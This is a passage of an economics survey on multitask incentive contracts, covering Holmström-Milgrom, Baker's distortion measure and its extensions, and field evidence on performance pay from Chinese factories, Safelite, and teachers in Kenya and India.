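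Anderson (1985), in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, examined 159 American sales districts belonging to 13 makers of electronic components. The harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely a firm was to use employees rather than outside agents. Employees were also more common where product lines were complex and where the district needed a lot of work besides selling. Neither company size nor the amount of travel made a difference.

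The theory predicts this pattern. Team selling, for example, makes it hard to say who made a sale, which raises σ² and makes commission costly. An independent representative would also spend no time on duties that benefit only the manufacturer. But Anderson took the results as general support for transaction cost theory, in the tradition of Williamson, and concluded that firms replace commission with surveillance when performance is hard to judge. Holmstrom and Milgrom reply that, except for confidential information, the variables specific to that theory, such as specialized training, mostly had no significant effect once the studies accounted for the difficulty of measurement.

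Evidence from the districts can't settle this dispute, because both theories predict that hard-to-judge work will go to employees. It also wasn't an independent test of the model, since Holmström says he and Milgrom wanted to explain these findings when they applied the model to sales forces.

Pay differs more sharply in fast food, where chains such as McDonald's and Burger King then owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a commission of at least 90 percent. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profits, though the restaurants were otherwise much alike. In the model, the franchisee owns the long-term value of the restaurant and will protect it even with strong incentives to sell today, while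 a salaried manager with the same incentives might let it run down.

Weak incentives for managers may raise the wages of the staff below them. In *Ownership, Agency and Wages*, Krueger compared pay at company-owned and franchised restaurants, on the grounds that salaried managers have less reason to supervise their staff closely. Assistant and shift managers earned 9 percent more at company-owned restaurants, and full-time crew earned 2 percent more. If the higher pay partly makes up for looser supervision, it offsets some of what the chains save by keeping managers' incentives weak.

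The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out in 2002 that riskier work often comes with stronger incentives, although a larger σ² should make them weaker. Holmström answers that the risk in Prendergast's model concerns how productive different actions will be, while σ² is error in measuring performance. When conditions change quickly and the agent can see what they require, giving her a larger stake encourages her to respond. A version of the multitask model in which she adapts her effort to circumstances can produce either stronger or weaker incentives for riskier work. This reconciles the theory with Prendergast's observation but makes it harder to test, since a researcher who sees only that a salesperson's results vary widely cannot tell which kind of risk is responsible.

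### Restricting what the agent may do

Lowering b on a measured task helps an unmeasured one by making it relatively more attractive. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström summarized this as "Don't incentivize competing tasks." An employer can also remove a competing activity, for example by forbidding private phone calls or outside work.

In the model of such rules, each hour the agent works for the employer is worth a fixed amount to the employer. The agent also has private activities that she values, and the employer can ban an activity but cannot limit the time she spends on a permitted one. She pursues each permitted activity until another hour of it is worth no more to her than b, her reward for an hour of the employer's work, so she spends more time on private activities when b is lower.

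Suppose an hour of work is worth $30 to the employer, and t hours of a private project are worth 40t − 10t² dollars to the agent. If she earns the full $30 an hour, she spends half an hour on the project. She gains $17.50 from it and the employer loses $15 of work, so the project is worth allowing. If she earns only $10 an hour, she spends an hour and a half on it. She then gains $37.50 and the employer loses $45 of work, so the employer should ban the project, although the project is unchanged.

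The cutoff in this example is $20, below which a ban raises the surplus. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that freedom and incentive strength should go together, and they interpret bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to poor measurement. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run errands during the day because she loses money on each one, while a clerk on a fixed wage has no such reason to hurry back. Holmström and Milgrom also expect pay to depend more on results for people who work from home, which they say seems to fit casual observation.

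A banned activity can still be useful. One private project may be worth more than another for any given amount of time and still be the one to forbid, because the agent would be tempted to spend too long on it.

The same reasoning gives a second explanation for the electronics firms. A company can stop its own employees from selling rival products more easily than it can stop independent representatives, so it may prefer employees when poor measurement makes commission too costly, whoever owns the customers' goodwill.

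### Dividing tasks between jobs

An employer with more than one worker can also assign easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. Holmström and Milgrom study two identical workers and a large number of small tasks, which the employer can assign in any way. They find that the two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Each would need an incentive to work on it, so each would bear the risk in the task's measure, and the employer would pay the risk premium twice for the same work.

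They also find that one agent should have the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The first gets strong incentives and works harder, and the second gets weak incentives and a lighter load. This split is best even though the agents have the same abilities and tastes. A strong reward in the first job can't draw attention away from hard-to-measure tasks, because that job includes none.

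For schools, this would mean giving different tasks to different teachers. Holmström mentions a proposal by the economist Derek Neal for more specialization of this kind. Some teachers would be responsible for social and other "soft" skills, and the school would not judge them by narrow test results. Other teachers could then have stronger incentives based on the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide work. Real tasks are not all small, and equalizing workloads may matter more than sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure. If the same luck affects two tasks, giving them to different people also helps because the employer can compare their results. Some tasks can't be separated at all. A machine operator decides both how fast and how carefully to work, and the employer can't assign the speed to one worker and the care to another.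 If the employer can't inspect the quality either, the main thing left to adjust is the piece rate.

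## 1992–2002: Baker's measure of how distorted a measure is

An employer whose main remaining choice is the piece rate needs to know how far to lower it. George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, derived an answer in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). The agent in his model doesn't mind risk, so the older argument for weak incentives doesn't apply to her. She also supplies only one kind of effort, so a bonus can't draw her away from another task. The best incentive for her is still often weak, because she works hardest when work raises the measure most, and her work may do the employer little good at those times.

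### A commission on revenue

Baker applied the model to sales commissions. A firm may want profit but pay its salespeople on revenue, because both sides can count revenue but may never agree on how to calculate the profit from one sale.

In an invented example, a salesperson has two kinds of week, equally common. In some weeks customers want the premium line, and an hour of selling brings in $100 of revenue and $30 of profit. In other weeks they want the discount line, and an hour brings in $200 of revenue but only $10 of profit. She knows which kind of week it is before she decides how long to work, but the firm doesn't know. Working e hours in a week is as bad for her as losing e²/2 dollars, so each extra hour is harder than the last.

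On a 10 percent commission, she earns $10 an hour in a premium week and $20 an hour in a discount week. She stops when the pay for another hour would no longer make up for the effort, after 10 hours in a premium week and 20 in a discount week. A firm that knew which kind of week it was and could set her hours would choose 30 hours in a premium week and 10 in a discount week.

| Commission | Hours, premium week | Hours, discount week | Average weekly surplus |
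| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | $94 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | $125 |
| 15% | 15 | 30 | $94 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | $0 |
| Firm sets the hours | 30 | 10 | $250 |

The best commission is 10 percent, which produces half the surplus the firm could get by setting the hours directly. A higher rate adds hours in the premium weeks, but it adds twice as many in the discount weeks. If both lines earned the same margin, the firm could set the commission equal to that margin, and she would work the right hours every week.

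To get the general result, write Vₑ for the amount that one more unit of effort adds to the true value, and Pₑ for the amount it adds to the measure. Both vary with the situation, which the agent observes and the principal doesn't. She chooses e = bPₑ. Writing E[ ] for the average over all situations, the average surplus is

b × E[VₑPₑ] − ½b² × E[Pₑ²]

and it is largest when

b = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

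In the sales example, this rate is 2,500 / 25,000, or 0.10. Both sides can gain by switching from any other rate to this one if they also adjust the salary, as Gibbons (2001) explains in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*.

The surplus falls symmetrically on either side of the best b. A rate half as large as it should be, or half as large again, loses a quarter of the possible gain, and a rate twice as large loses all of it. Above twice the best rate, the agent's extra effort costs more than it is worth and the loss has no limit, whereas a rate that is too low can lose no more than the possible gain. An employer who is unsure of the best rate therefore has some reason to lean toward a weak one.

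### Correlation at the margin

The formula is easier to interpret after a change of units that makes Vₑ and Pₑ each average 1. Let σᵥ and σₚ be their standard deviations, which describe how much the effect of effort varies between situations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. (In Schnedler's formula ρ stood for something else.) The average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the averages, so

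b = (ρσᵥσₚ + 1) / (σₚ² + 1)

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. This is true, for example, when an hour of work is equally likely to add 0 or 2 to the value, and equally likely to add 0 or 2 to the measure.

| ρ | Best b | Share of attainable surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0 | 0% |

At a correlation of 1, the agent works exactly when work is valuable, and she should keep the full value she adds. At −1, she would work only when work is worthless, so the principal should pay her nothing for the measure. A correlation of zero still justifies half-strength incentives, because an hour of work is worth 1 on average, even though the hours she works are unrelated to that value. If b were 1 in that case, her effort would cost as much as it produced.

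The correlation alone doesn't determine the best rate. In the sales example, the correlation is −1 because high-revenue weeks are always low-profit weeks. The firm should still pay a commission, because every hour of selling earns something and the hours don't differ enough in value to cancel that out. After the change of units, the firm's best b is 0.75.

ρ describes the effects of effort, and an employer who looks only at whether past values of P and V moved together can be badly misled. Take the case in the table with ρ = −1, and suppose that everyone works one hour. Now add the state of the economy to both the value and the measure, as a shared shock with a variance of 99. In the employer's records, value and measure have a correlation of 0.98. The best b is still zero, because the agent can't change the economy, and her own effort raises the measure only when it is worthless. Conversely,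 let effort affect both equally and add luck with a variance of 99 to the measure alone. The correlation in the records falls to 0.10, but the best b for an agent who doesn't mind risk is 1.

Baker's analysis of gaming rests on the same distinction. An agent games a measure when she uses what she knows about it to raise P in ways that add little to V. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) gives similar examples: a bank manager makes bad loans to increase the number of loans, a hospital runs tests that don't help patients, and a professor designs a course to please the students who will rate it. The number of loans may track the health of the branch quite well before anyone is paid on it, but a bonus gives the manager a reason to make loans that raise the number without improving the branch's health.

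This also explains why some organizations collect a measure without basing pay on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) note in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that Baker later discussed a school system that gives standardized tests but does not reward teachers for the scores. The scores may be informative partly because little depends on them.

### The angle between two directions

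In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker replaced the varying situations with several tasks and summarized distortion in one number. Let a be the list of the agent's efforts, f the list of what a unit of each adds to the true value, and g the list of what a unit of each adds to the measure. With two tasks,

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

and economists abbreviate these sums as f·a and g·a. The cost of effort is (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The tasks don't compete for the agent's time, so the model leaves out the substitution that drives Holmström and Milgrom's results.

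If f and g are drawn as arrows from the same point, f points toward the mix of efforts the principal would like, and g points toward the mix that raises the measure fastest. Baker measures distortion by the angle between them, θ. At 0° the measure is undistorted, and at 90° effort that follows the measure adds nothing to the true value.

The agent chooses a = bg, so the contract can move her along the arrow g but never off it. The surplus is then

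b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

where |g| is the length of the arrow, the square root of g₁² + g₂². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best incentive strength, and using the fact that f·g = |f||g| cos θ,

b = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

Substituting this b into the surplus gives ½|f|² cos²θ. If the principal could dictate effort, he would choose a = f and get ½|f|². The best contract therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of that surplus.

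Suppose a teacher's lessons in basic skills and in higher-order thinking are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), while the test responds mostly to basic skills, with g = (1.4, 0.2). Then f·g is 1.6 and both arrows have a squared length of 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and the angle is about 37°. The attainable surplus is 1.

| b | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Surplus |
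| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| District dictates effort | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising b from 0.8 to 2 increases both efforts and raises the value V from 1.28 to 3.2. But the teacher's cost of effort rises from 0.64 to 4, and the district has to cover that cost or she will leave. In this model, a bonus that is too large does harm only because the district pays more for effort on basic skills than that effort is worth.

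The cos²θ result has a geometric explanation. With this cost function, the surplus falls short of the attainable amount by half the squared distance between the effort the agent chooses and the effort the principal wants. The best b leads her to choose the point on the line through g nearest to f. The remaining gap between that point and f, which no value of b can close, lowers the surplus by 0.36 in the example.

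As the angle between f and g widens, the share of the attainable surplus captured falls slowly at first and then quickly. When f and g are equally long, the best b at 30° is 0.87, which captures 75 percent of the surplus, and the best b at 60° is 0.5, which captures 25 percent. Setting b at 1, which would be right for an undistorted measure, yields no surplus at 60°.

The 1992 model has the same structure, with effort in each situation treated as a separate task. For the salesperson's effort in premium and discount weeks, f = (30, 10) and g = (100, 200). These vectors are 45° apart, and cos² 45° is the one half found above.

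The ratio |f|/|g| matters because b depends on units. If the district reports test results out of 1,000 instead of 100, the best bonus per point is one tenth as large and the teacher behaves as before. The incentive is therefore weak only if b is smaller than the b that would suit an undistorted measure on the same scale, and a small b alone doesn't show that the measure is distorted.

### Distortion and risk

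If the agent dislikes risk and the measure includes noise with variance σ², the risk premium from the earlier models returns, and the best incentive becomes

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus then splits into three factors:

surplus = ½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The first factor is the attainable surplus, the second is the share left after distortion, and the third is the share left after risk. If rσ² is 2 in the teacher's case, the third factor is one half, so the best b drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the surplus from 0.64 to 0.32.

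Distortion and noise both lower b but need different remedies. If the district adds more questions of the same type to the test, luck will average out and the third factor will approach 1, but θ will not change. To reduce θ, the district has to test different things.

Employers often have to accept more distortion in a measure to get less noise, or the reverse. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) gives the case of a firm that judges its chief executive on accounting numbers instead of the stock price. The accounting numbers expose her less to events outside her control, but they may also make her too short-sighted. Budde's factors show when such a trade is worthwhile. In the teacher's case, the exact but distorted test captures 64 percent of the attainable surplus. The district does better with this test once rσ² exceeds 1.125, because an undistorted measure with the same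 |g|² of 2 then captures less than 64 percent.

According to Kaarbøe and Olsen, Baker used this trade-off to explain why employers may give little weight to a measure with a high signal-to-noise ratio, because a precise measure can still point in the wrong direction. They also note that when there is noise, the best b doesn't always fall as the measure becomes more sensitive to effort. A more sensitive measure needs a smaller b to produce the same effort, but it also carries less risk per unit of effort, which favors more effort. When |g|² is below rσ², the second effect is larger and b rises.

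### When the angle gives the wrong ranking

The cos²θ result assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that effort on one doesn't make another harder or easier. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) lets agents differ in how hard they find each task. An agent then puts more effort into tasks that are easy for her relative to what they add to the measure, so the best b depends on her abilities as well as on the measure.

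With the same teacher and a noise-free test, the best b is 0.8 and the contract captures 64 percent of the attainable surplus. If her cost of effort on higher-order thinking were only a quarter as high, the best b would rise to about 1.04, because the bonus would produce more of the neglected lessons. The share of surplus captured would fall to 46 percent, because the district would want far more of those lessons than a bonus based on the test can elicit. If her cost of effort on basic skills were a quarter as high instead, the best b would be about 0.74 and the share 85 percent. The angle between f and g is 37° in all three cases. Thiele concludes that an employer may have good reason to give two people different contracts for identical jobs.

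In Budde's example, only the first of two tasks has value to the principal, but effort on each makes the other easier. One measure counts the first task alone and is undistorted, while another counts both tasks equally, at an angle of 45°. With the second measure, the principal can obtain three quarters of the attainable surplus, rather than the half that the angle would suggest, because the principal wants some effort on both tasks. If both measures have the same ratio of signal to noise and the agent is risk-averse enough (r above 2 in Budde's numbers), the principal does better with the distorted one. Schnedler had found that a distorted measure could be better when tasks differ in difficulty, and Budde traces the apparent paradox to a definition of risk that ignores the agent's effort costs. His corrected formula keeps the same two factors, distortion and risk, but includes those costs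 in each.

Other incentives can also change the advice. Kaarbøe and Olsen add a career to Baker's model, so that a teacher who looks talented this year earns more next year. In the basic version, a better-aligned measure still calls for a stronger bonus. But suppose parents and other schools also notice something that can't be written into a contract, such as how lively her classes look, and this is a poor guide to what the children learn. She will spend effort on making her classes look lively. The school may have to keep the bonus high to draw her effort away from this, so a more distorted measure can go together with a larger b.

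### Keeping the agent guessing

In the contracts so far, the employer announces the pay rule in advance, and the agent can plan around it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of a subject the examiners would test, so they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when an employer gains from this kind of uncertainty.

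Their agent has two tasks, both measured. She finds one easier than the other, and only she knows which. The employer wants a balance between the two. If he announces equal pay for both, she does only the easier one. To get her to do both, he would have to pay just enough extra for the harder task to offset the difference in difficulty, but he doesn't know which task that is.

Letting the agent choose between two contracts also fails. The principal would intend a contract that pays extra for task 2 for an agent who finds that task hard. But an agent who finds it easy would like the contract even more, because she could do only task 2 and collect the higher rate. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

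In their alternative, the employer uses a coin toss to commit to one of two linear pay rules, each of which favors a different task, and doesn't reveal which until the work is done. Suppose the favored task pays $10 a unit and the other pays nothing, and the agent finds task 2 a tenth harder than task 1. If she puts 4 units of effort into task 1, the effort costs her $8 and she earns either $40 or nothing. If she puts 2 units into each, the effort costs her $8.82 and she earns $20 either way. Splitting her effort removes the risk for an extra 82 cents and leaves her average pay the same, so an agent who dislikes risk enough will split it.

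An agent who doesn't mind risk would respond only to the average of the two rules. That average rewards both tasks equally, so she would do the easier one, as she would under an announced contract. The coin toss therefore works only because the agent is risk-averse, which in the standard model is a reason to lower b.

The employer has to pay the agent extra for the risk that remains from the coin toss. For any such scheme, an announced contract exists that produces the same total effort with less risk. An announced contract is therefore better if the employer already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent barely dislikes risk, or if the employer doesn't value balance much. The opaque scheme beats every announced linear contract when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very averse to risk and the measures contain little noise. In the limit, the employer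 does as well as if he knew the agent's preference.

This comparison covers only contracts that are linear once the coin has landed. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear contract with no coin toss could do better, but set it aside as too complicated to describe or understand. Opacity also requires a measure of every task that matters, because a contract with a coin toss still can't reward something nobody measures. It would help a district that tests both arithmetic and essay writing, but not the homeowner who has no measure of her builder's care.

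### Hiring someone with the opposite bias

An employer can also leave the strong incentive in place and choose an agent whose own preferences offset it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) studies a manager who divides a fixed resource, such as money or time, between profit, which the firm measures well, and environmental impact, which it measures badly. Holmström and Milgrom might separate the two goals into different jobs, but here dividing the resource is a single decision that one person has to make.

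As in Baker's 1992 model, the manager knows more than the firm about how productive each use of the resource will be and how much it will raise each measure. The firm pays her on both measures, at rates b₁ for impact and b₂ for profit. A high b₂ is useful because it makes her act on what she knows about profit. A high b₁ would make her pursue better ratings instead of real impact, so the firm sets b₁ below b₂. But the unequal rates lead her to put too much of the resource toward profit. If the firm lowered b₂ to correct this, she would use less of her knowledge.

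The firm can instead hire someone who would put more into impact than it wants if pay didn't depend on either measure. Her bias is the difference between the share she would choose and the share the firm prefers before it takes account of her private information. Let c be her cost of departing from her preferred share, k the firm's cost of departing from its own, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ Baker's marginal correlation for impact and for profit. When all the standard deviations are 1, the best bias toward impact is

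(ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

Suppose ρ₁ is 0.1, ρ₂ is 0.9, and c and k are both 1. The best manager for the firm is then biased toward impact, and would devote 20 percentage points more of the resource to it than the firm would. The firm would set b₁ at 0.18 and b₂ at 0.32 for an unbiased manager, who shares its preferences, and at 0.15 and 0.35 for the biased one. On average, the biased manager's incentives cancel her bias and she chooses the share the firm prefers, but she responds more to what she learns about profit. Performance pay adds 0.152 to the surplus with the unbiased manager and 0.165, about 9 percent more, with the biased one, so most of the benefit comes from the pay contract even when the measures are this unequal.

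If the firm measures both goals equally well, the best bias is zero. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also find that the firm should hire someone who shares its preferences when the manager has no useful private information, or when the measures are perfect or worthless. Their later paper with Edmans uses the same model and stresses that bias differs from motivation. If the firm could observe everything and dictate the manager's decision, a manager who cares about impact more than the firm wants would only hurt the firm.

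Many companies announce a social purpose but tie executives' pay almost entirely to the stock price, which critics call greenwashing. Chaigneau and colleagues use the result to offer another explanation. In the model, a company that sincerely values impact might write such a contract because it relies on the manager's own convictions for impact and needs strong profit incentives to counterbalance them. But a company that cared nothing for impact would also tie pay to profit, so we can't tell from the contract alone whether a company is sincere. A better test would be whether companies with poor measures of impact hire more impact-minded managers, as the model predicts. That test requires evidence about what managers want, which they have reason to misrepresent. In an extension where managers signal their preferences through donations, volunteering or earlier business decisions, Chaigneau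 and colleagues find that managers may exaggerate or understate how much their preferences differ, depending on how firms and managers are matched.

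## Since the 1990s: Tests in workplaces, schools and public programs

To test whether a strong reward for a partial measure does harm, a researcher must observe some part of the job that the employer does not reward. In most workplaces the employer can observe it too, so workers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to do it well even though their pay doesn't depend on it. A study may therefore find no trade-off even though one would appear if the employer stopped monitoring that part of the job.

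The theory also predicts two kinds of harm. The unmeasured work gets worse in Holmström and Milgrom's model, while in Baker's it need not suffer, and the harm is extra effort that does little except raise the measure.

### Factory workers and secret inspectors

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the closest test of the first prediction, an experiment run between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, in southeastern China. The 126 workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices, or assembled simple clock parts. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it and did not record who had made faulty units. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

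After a baseline period, each worker spent one round (usually a day) with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid a fixed amount for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above normal output. The bonus added about 40 percent to base pay. In the other round, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output was 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The defect rate, meaning the share of possible mistakes that workers actually made, rose by 72 percent according to the main estimate. That estimate uses logarithms, and because about a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects, the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every record. The simple average rose less, from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and that difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues report that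 defects also rise with other constants and without logarithms.

The letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline. When the researchers compared each worker with herself, the letter caused no significant increase in defects. Workers could therefore speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, which suggests that the bonus led them to take less care. But they sped up much more for the bonus than for the letter, and mistakes may be harder to avoid at higher speeds.

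The trade-off appeared only among workers who normally earned an hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers who already earned piece rates produced about 4 percent more, with no significant change in defects. The journal version by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reports the same contrast. The researchers suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. If so, those workers may have given up some quality before the experiment began, as the model predicts for anyone on a piece rate. The factories did different work, so comparing their normal defect rates can't show whether this happened.

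Output rose under the bonus even after subtracting defects. Whether the employer gained depends on the cost of a defect. If each unit can have only one defect, the simple averages imply roughly 1.2 defects in 100 units made without the bonus and 1.9 in the 116 units made with it. A defect would have to cost about 25 times as much as a unit is worth to cancel the value of the extra output. That seems unlikely for a badly packed clock, but it could easily be true of a part for a car's brakes.

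### When bad work costs the worker

The best-known study of piece rates concerns Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company switched its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per window, and guaranteed them roughly their old wage if they earned less. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months and found that output per worker rose by about 36 percent. The same installer produced about 20 percent more, and much of the remaining gain came from changes in the workforce, as productive installers became more likely to stay. In the published article, Lazear (2000) puts the total gain at 44 percent and reports that profits also rose.

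Safelite introduced the scheme region by region, not as an experiment, and new managers had recently taken over. Lazear could compare installers before and after the change and allow for the season and the year, but other changes the new managers made may account for some of the gain.

A hurried installer can damage a windshield or fit it badly. Most such faults soon show up as broken glass, and the company can tell who did the job. Under one of its rules, that installer had to redo the work unpaid and buy the replacement glass before taking another paid job, so he paid for the damage himself, like the driver who owns her van. Under another rule, a randomly chosen colleague did the repair unpaid, which gave that colleague a reason to complain to the installer at fault. Lazear's 1996 paper gives no figures for quality before and after the change, so it doesn't show that quality was maintained.

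Checks on quality may also explain why other studies found little harm. Hossain and List had run an earlier experiment at one of the factories in the Chinese study, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a trial in which an economics journal paid referees for prompt reports. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

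A quality check protects only the parts of a job that it covers. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi compared technicians on piece rates with technicians on hourly wages at a large home-services firm. The piece-rate technicians finished jobs faster and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. A firm can trace a faulty repair to the technician more easily than it can put a price on a brusque visit. The homeowner in Holmström and Milgrom's example faced the same problem with her builder's courtesy and advice.

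### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In schools, researchers can test students on what the reward leaves out. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a group of 100. The other 50 schools served as a comparison group. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer evaluated the program in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. They went to all teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools that did best, or improved most, on district exams.

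To discourage schools from keeping weak students away, the formula gave any student who missed the exams a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English. By the second year, program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on this formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a student in the middle of the distribution from the 50th to the 54th percentile.)

Nearly two thirds of that gain came from more students taking the exams. A student who took them scored 38 on average, and one who didn't counted as about 13, so each additional student who took them added about 25 points to the school's total, even without any extra learning. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which raised the average by 0.07 × 25, or about 1.8 points. The students who took the exams scored about 1.7 points higher, but only 59 percent of students took them, so this added 1.0 point to the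 average.

The charity also gave its own exams, with no prizes attached. In the second year, when these consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, the difference between program and comparison schools was close to zero. Teachers in program schools came to school no more often and set no more homework, although three quarters of those interviewed said they had increased it. Students dropped out at the same rate in both groups. Headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions, in which teachers tell students never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. Program schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on the others. In the year after the prizes ended, their advantage on the formula disappeared.

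The Kenyan result fits Baker's model better than Holmström and Milgrom's. Teachers mostly raised the measure in ways that taught children little, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that anything else got worse. Some of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and the gap between the results on the two sets of exams is not statistically significant.

There is also nonexperimental evidence from the United States. A Kentucky program raised scores on the rewarded test by more than half a standard deviation but had much smaller effects on another test. Researchers estimated that 4 to 5 percent of elementary teachers in Chicago helped students cheat, and found that cheating increased after the stakes went up. School districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on test days.

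### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, had different results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly divided 300 government primary schools into three groups of 100. In the first group, each teacher earned a bonus based on her own students' progress in math and language. In the second, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. The third group had no bonus. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above a threshold, which was five points in the first year. The researchers expected the average bonus to be about 3 percent of a year's salary.

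After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored higher in two subjects that didn't count toward the bonuses, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies.

The researchers tried to find out whether the children had learned more or had only become better at tests. Outside teams gave the exams, and graders marked them centrally the same day. Students in bonus schools improved about as much on new questions as on repeated ones. They also improved on questions that tested familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form and on questions that required a written answer. Glewwe and colleagues remained cautious because test-taking skills might carry over to other subjects and even to unfamiliar questions. The gains on written answers make it unlikely that multiple-choice tricks explain the whole result.

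Muralidharan and Sundararaman also examined why the unrewarded subjects improved. Students who had made more progress in math and language did better in science and social studies, whether or not their teachers could earn a bonus; a child who reads better, for example, can learn more from a science book. After allowing for that progress, they found little difference between bonus and comparison schools, apart from a small and statistically weak shortfall in science in the second year. They conclude that teachers did nothing different in the unrewarded subjects.

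In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, this kind of spillover makes an hour of the rewarded work more valuable, which raises B₁ and justifies a stronger bonus. It isn't evidence about C₁₂, the effect of one task on the teacher's cost of doing the other. The shortfall in science might even reflect some competition between the tasks, though too little to outweigh the benefit of better reading.

### Job training and a test for distortion

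Researchers often can't assign rewards at random, especially when the agent is a whole public agency, but in job training Congress had written down the true objective. According to *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 told officials to judge programs for adults by how much taking part increased employment and earnings and reduced welfare dependency. The standards in use instead measured employment and earnings after training. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) points out that providers could meet them by training people better, or by replacing hard-to-train clients with people who were easier to place.

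Suppose one applicant would earn $9,000 a year without training and $10,000 with it, while another would earn $2,000 without it and $7,000 with it. The second gains five times as much, but the agency looks better if it enrolls the first, who would earn more after training.

Courty and Marschke devised a way to detect this kind of response. In *A General Test of Gaming*, an early version of their work, they compare the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to count, and infer that agencies are gaming the measure if the correlation falls. In an invented example, before rewards begin, three agencies' training adds $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 to a trainee's earnings, and their former trainees earn $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000, so the correlation is 1. Once the measure counts, the weakest agency recruits people with better prospects. Its trainees' earnings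 rise to $12,000 although its training still adds only $1,000, and the correlation drops to −0.5.

In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke use data from a public-sector organization and find evidence consistent with distortion, as Baker's analysis of gaming predicts.

A lower correlation could have other causes. If rewards led the weakest agencies to train as well as the best, the agencies would differ less in what they achieved, and more of the difference in their scores would be due to luck. A lower correlation also does not mean that the true objective suffered. In the invented case, the trainees gain exactly as much as before, and they could have gained more while the correlation fell.

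### Why the results differ

The theory's own variables explain a good deal of the variation, although no experiment changed them one at a time.

| Study | How the tasks interact | Effort without the reward | Check on unrewarded work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, hourly workers | Speed competes with care | Steady work, with room for more | Few inspections, none traced to a worker |
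| Lazear | Speed probably competes with care | About 2.7 windows a day | Installer pays for faults |
| Glewwe and colleagues | No clear competition | About 20 percent of teachers absent | No penalty in the prize scheme |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | Progress in language helps other subjects | About 25 percent of teachers absent | Separate tests, with no reward |

Crowding out was clearest among the Chinese hourly workers, for whom all three conditions for it held. Working carefully slowed them down, they were already taking care that they could cut back, and nobody could trace a mistake to them. Safelite's installers probably faced a similar choice between speed and care, but a mistake cost them money.

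Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute their result partly to how little teachers did without a bonus. Their model extends Baker's framework to include Holmström and Milgrom's idea that workers make some effort without incentive pay. On a typical day, a quarter of teachers in Indian primary schools were absent and fewer than half were teaching, so a bonus had little good work to displace. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but teachers worked harder when they were there.

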